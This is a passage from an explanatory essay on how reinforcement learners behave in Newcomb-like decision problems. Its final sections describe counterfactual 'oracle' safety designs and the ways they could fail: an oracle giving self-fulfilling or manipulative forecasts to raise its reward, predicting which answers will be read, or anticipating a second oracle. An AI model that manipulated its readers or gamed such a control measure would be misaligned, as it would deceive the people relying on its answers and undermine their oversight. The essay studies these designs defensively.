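| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 |

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average at every p, so the learner keeps lowering p until it reaches 0.01. The blocks have to be millions of rounds long because $1,000 is tiny compared with the random variation in what the box holds. Each comparison is correct, but the learner's income falls from $990,010 a round to $10,990. The learner compares the two acts only at the same p, so it doesn't account for the box being full more often when p was higher.

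The second predictor foresees every draw. Taking one box now earns an average of $1,000,000 and taking both earns an average of $1,000, whatever p is. The learner raises p to 0.99 and earns an average of $990,010 a round.

The same learning rule therefore leads to CDT's advice against the first predictor and EDT's advice against the second. The learner records averages without any theory of causes, and these averages depend on whether its random draws are correlated with what is in the box.

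A weak correlation is enough. Suppose the predictor foresees a fraction g of the draws and uses p for the rest. The averages are

one box: 1,000,000 × (g + (1 − g)p)

both boxes: 1,000,000 × (1 − g)p + 1,000.

The first is larger whenever g is above 0.001, whatever p is, so a predictor who foresees two draws in a thousand can teach the learner to take one box.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, reaches a similar result for a single choice. The predictor has all of the player's data and more, calculates a probability that she will take one box, and fills the box with that probability. Taking both boxes has the higher expected reward if she thinks the predictor learns nothing more about her choice from the extra data, but taking one box is better if she thinks the extra data make the predictor nearly omniscient.

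With the usual payoffs, the predictor needs very little extra information to make taking one box worth more than taking both. Suppose the player gives herself an even chance of taking one box, and the predictor's data always move that probability to either 0.52 or 0.48. Taking one box is then worth $500,800 and taking both is worth $500,200. These are conditional expectations, so a causal decision theorist would still take both.

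### Where a learner can settle

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied a more general form of the first kind of predictor in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their *Newcomblike decision processes*, the reward can depend directly on the agent's policy (its probability of picking each act) as well as on the act it picks.

One of their examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful driving does well in this experiment. But if the manufacturer then makes all its cars drive carefully and people know it, some drivers will cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes part of the safety benefit. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a particular day, but not the effect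 of being known as a careful driver.

Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the probabilities is realistic for AI. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone who has its source code may be able to work out the odds. However, the program calculates its pseudo-random sequence from a starting number, called a seed, so someone who also knew the seed could foresee every draw, like the second predictor.

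The agents estimate the value of each act and favour the one with the highest estimate. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes that act, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an act at random. A *softmax* agent gives every act some probability, with more for higher estimates, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Both kinds of agent explore less over time.

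The main theorem assumes that the agent eventually takes the acts with the highest estimates almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Any policy it settles on must then be ratifiable, like the stable choices in Damascus, meaning that every act the agent still uses is at least as good as the alternatives, given that policy. If another act were better, the agent would eventually discover this by exploring and change its policy.

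In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes passes this test. Bell and colleagues set the prizes at 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, but an agent that keeps exploring can't settle on taking one box. An agent that stops exploring can, because it may never discover that taking both would have earned 15.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will spend most of its time taking both boxes. Suppose an ε-greedy agent keeps one lifetime average of its payoffs for each act. To simplify, suppose also that the opaque box is full whenever the agent favours one box and empty whenever it favours both. The agent starts by favouring one box, with an average of $1,000,000. When it first explores by taking both, it gets $1,001,000, so it then favours both. The opaque box is now empty, so the agent gets $1,000 the next time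 it takes both. This lowers its average for both boxes to $501,000, and it goes back to favouring one box.

The agent would need 999 more exploratory rounds, at $1,001,000 each, to bring that average above $1,000,000 again. It never settles on a single choice, but it takes one box nearly all the time, because its average for one box comes from rounds when the box was full. An agent that starts by favouring both boxes finds the box empty when it takes only one, so it keeps favouring both. Bell and colleagues' conditions for long-run frequencies allow either result.

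### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, if Death knows only the traveller's probabilities, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. An ε-greedy agent always favours one city, so it can't settle on this policy or any other, but a softmax agent sometimes can. Bell and colleagues simulated a version where the agent gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds it in Aleppo. The best policy in this version, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The simulated agents reliably reached it if their temperature fell slowly enough.

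Slow cooling doesn't always help. In what Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem, an agent has three options, and the only ratifiable policy is to use them equally often. But when the agent is close to an even mixture, the rewards lead it to move further away. Bell and colleagues proved that softmax agents almost surely never settle on the even mixture.

Bell and colleagues suspect, but couldn't prove, that ε-greedy agents also never settle on a policy in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always played rock would draw every round and get 0. But when an ε-greedy agent mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and the agent learns by exploring that paper wins. Once it switches to paper, scissors starts to win, and so on. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a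 third of the time, which loses an average of 3 a round. In five simulated runs, the agents kept switching from one favourite move to the next, and each cycle took longer than the last.

### Randomising something other than the act

The learner in Newcomb's problem could experiment with policies instead. Suppose it sets p to 0.01 or 0.99 at random for each block and compares its total income. It averages $10,990 a round when p is 0.01 and $990,010 when p is 0.99, so it chooses 0.99, even though the predictor still can't foresee any individual draw.

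A randomised trial measures the effect of whatever the experimenter randomises. A learner that randomises its acts finds out what each act does while the policy stays the same, and if it randomises its policy, it also finds out how the predictor responds to the policy. A causal decision theorist can accept both results, since the policy is set before the predictor reads it. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies. These learners generally settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

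What an agent learns also depends on who calculates its reward. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the overseer uses EDT and sees which boxes the agent takes but not what is inside. Taking one box then scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000. The agent's choice causes the score, so even an agent that follows CDT will take one box.

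Experiments with simple learners go back at least to *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which found that these learners learned the act with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. It concluded that their behavior depends most on what one rewards and how.

Bell and colleagues left other kinds of learners to later work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem as an example for agents that consider a set of possible environments and prepare for the worst one instead of averaging over them. It argues that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the problem's causal structure.

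### When only a malfunction makes the agent do something else

Exploration is informative because a random draw affects the reward only through the act. An agent that departs from its habits for some other reason can learn something false. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes a poor option, and takes the best one only when cosmic rays hit it.

Suppose the options are $1 and $100, and the agent needs a $1,000 repair after being hit. Whenever it has taken the $100, it has ended up $900 worse off. If it follows EDT and relies on these records, it will keep taking the $1. The records are accurate, but they don't show what would happen if a healthy agent took the $100. The pattern in them also persists, because an agent that avoids the $100 never gets any other evidence about it.

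An agent that never malfunctions can have a worse problem. If it is certain that it will take the $1, it assigns probability zero to taking the $100, so probabilities conditional on taking the $100 are undefined. *Embedded Agency* explains why this is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian models. These models assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own source code should already know what it will do.

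A little deliberate exploration corrects the false lesson. Suppose cosmic rays make the agent take the $100 once in a million rounds, and it also tries the $100 at random once in 100,000 rounds. In ten of every eleven rounds where it takes the $100, the agent is working properly. Its average result from taking the $100 is 100 − 1,000/11, or about $9, which is better than $1.

But exploration isn't always a safe remedy, since it cost the learner in Newcomb's problem most of its income against the first predictor.

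### Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction

A random device can also determine which situation a prediction is about. In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. For example, a forecast that a company will do well may attract investors who then make it do well. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could earn more reward by choosing self-fulfilling answers, and a very capable one might manipulate the people who read them.

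Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding some of the answers at random. They call this an *erasure*. When it happens, nobody ever reads the answer, but an automatic system records it, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

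R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the best answer on average is the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)².

The oracle can be rewarded only when its answer is erased, so it does best by giving the expected value of F *given an erasure*. The answer can't influence that value, because nobody reads an erased answer. If erasures happen 1 percent of the time, people can still read the other 99 percent of the answers, each of which predicts what would happen if nobody read it.

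Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6.

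The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its public forecasts remained wrong because it was predicting what would have happened if they had not been made public. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts could have correctly predicted 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The random device makes the two readings of "if" agree here. "If there was an erasure, the company made 6" is an evidential conditional. Because erasures have no connection with how the company was going to do, the counterfactual "If there had been an erasure, the company would have made 6" is also true. The two readings could disagree if people chose which answers to hide. If they hid mostly gloomy forecasts, for instance, the erased cases would include too many failing companies.

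The oracle also must not be able to predict the device's result. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, it would score zero whatever it said, and would have no incentive to be accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the second oracle's answer, which could be manipulative. Even without such a plan, if each oracle's answer had an independent 1 percent chance of being erased, then whenever one answer was hidden, the other would almost always be public. Using the same random draw to decide both erasures would avoid this.

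The design also works only if people can check the answer after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must still test the treatment even when the answer has been erased.

Later work simplified the proposal. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the proposal doesn't need a reward function, because a system that predicts the next item in a sequence can use the same idea. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the proposal as ordinary training on examples picked at random.

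*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world next to a counterfactual one where nobody reads the oracle's answer. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual one. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers are erased only in the model the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the predictions are only as good as the model is at representing what happens when nobody reads them.

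*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also points out that when we ask about future dangers, we want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. An oracle that assumes nobody will read its answer can predict a flood that people then prevent. But if some answers really are erased, there will occasionally be a flood that the oracle predicted and nobody was warned about.
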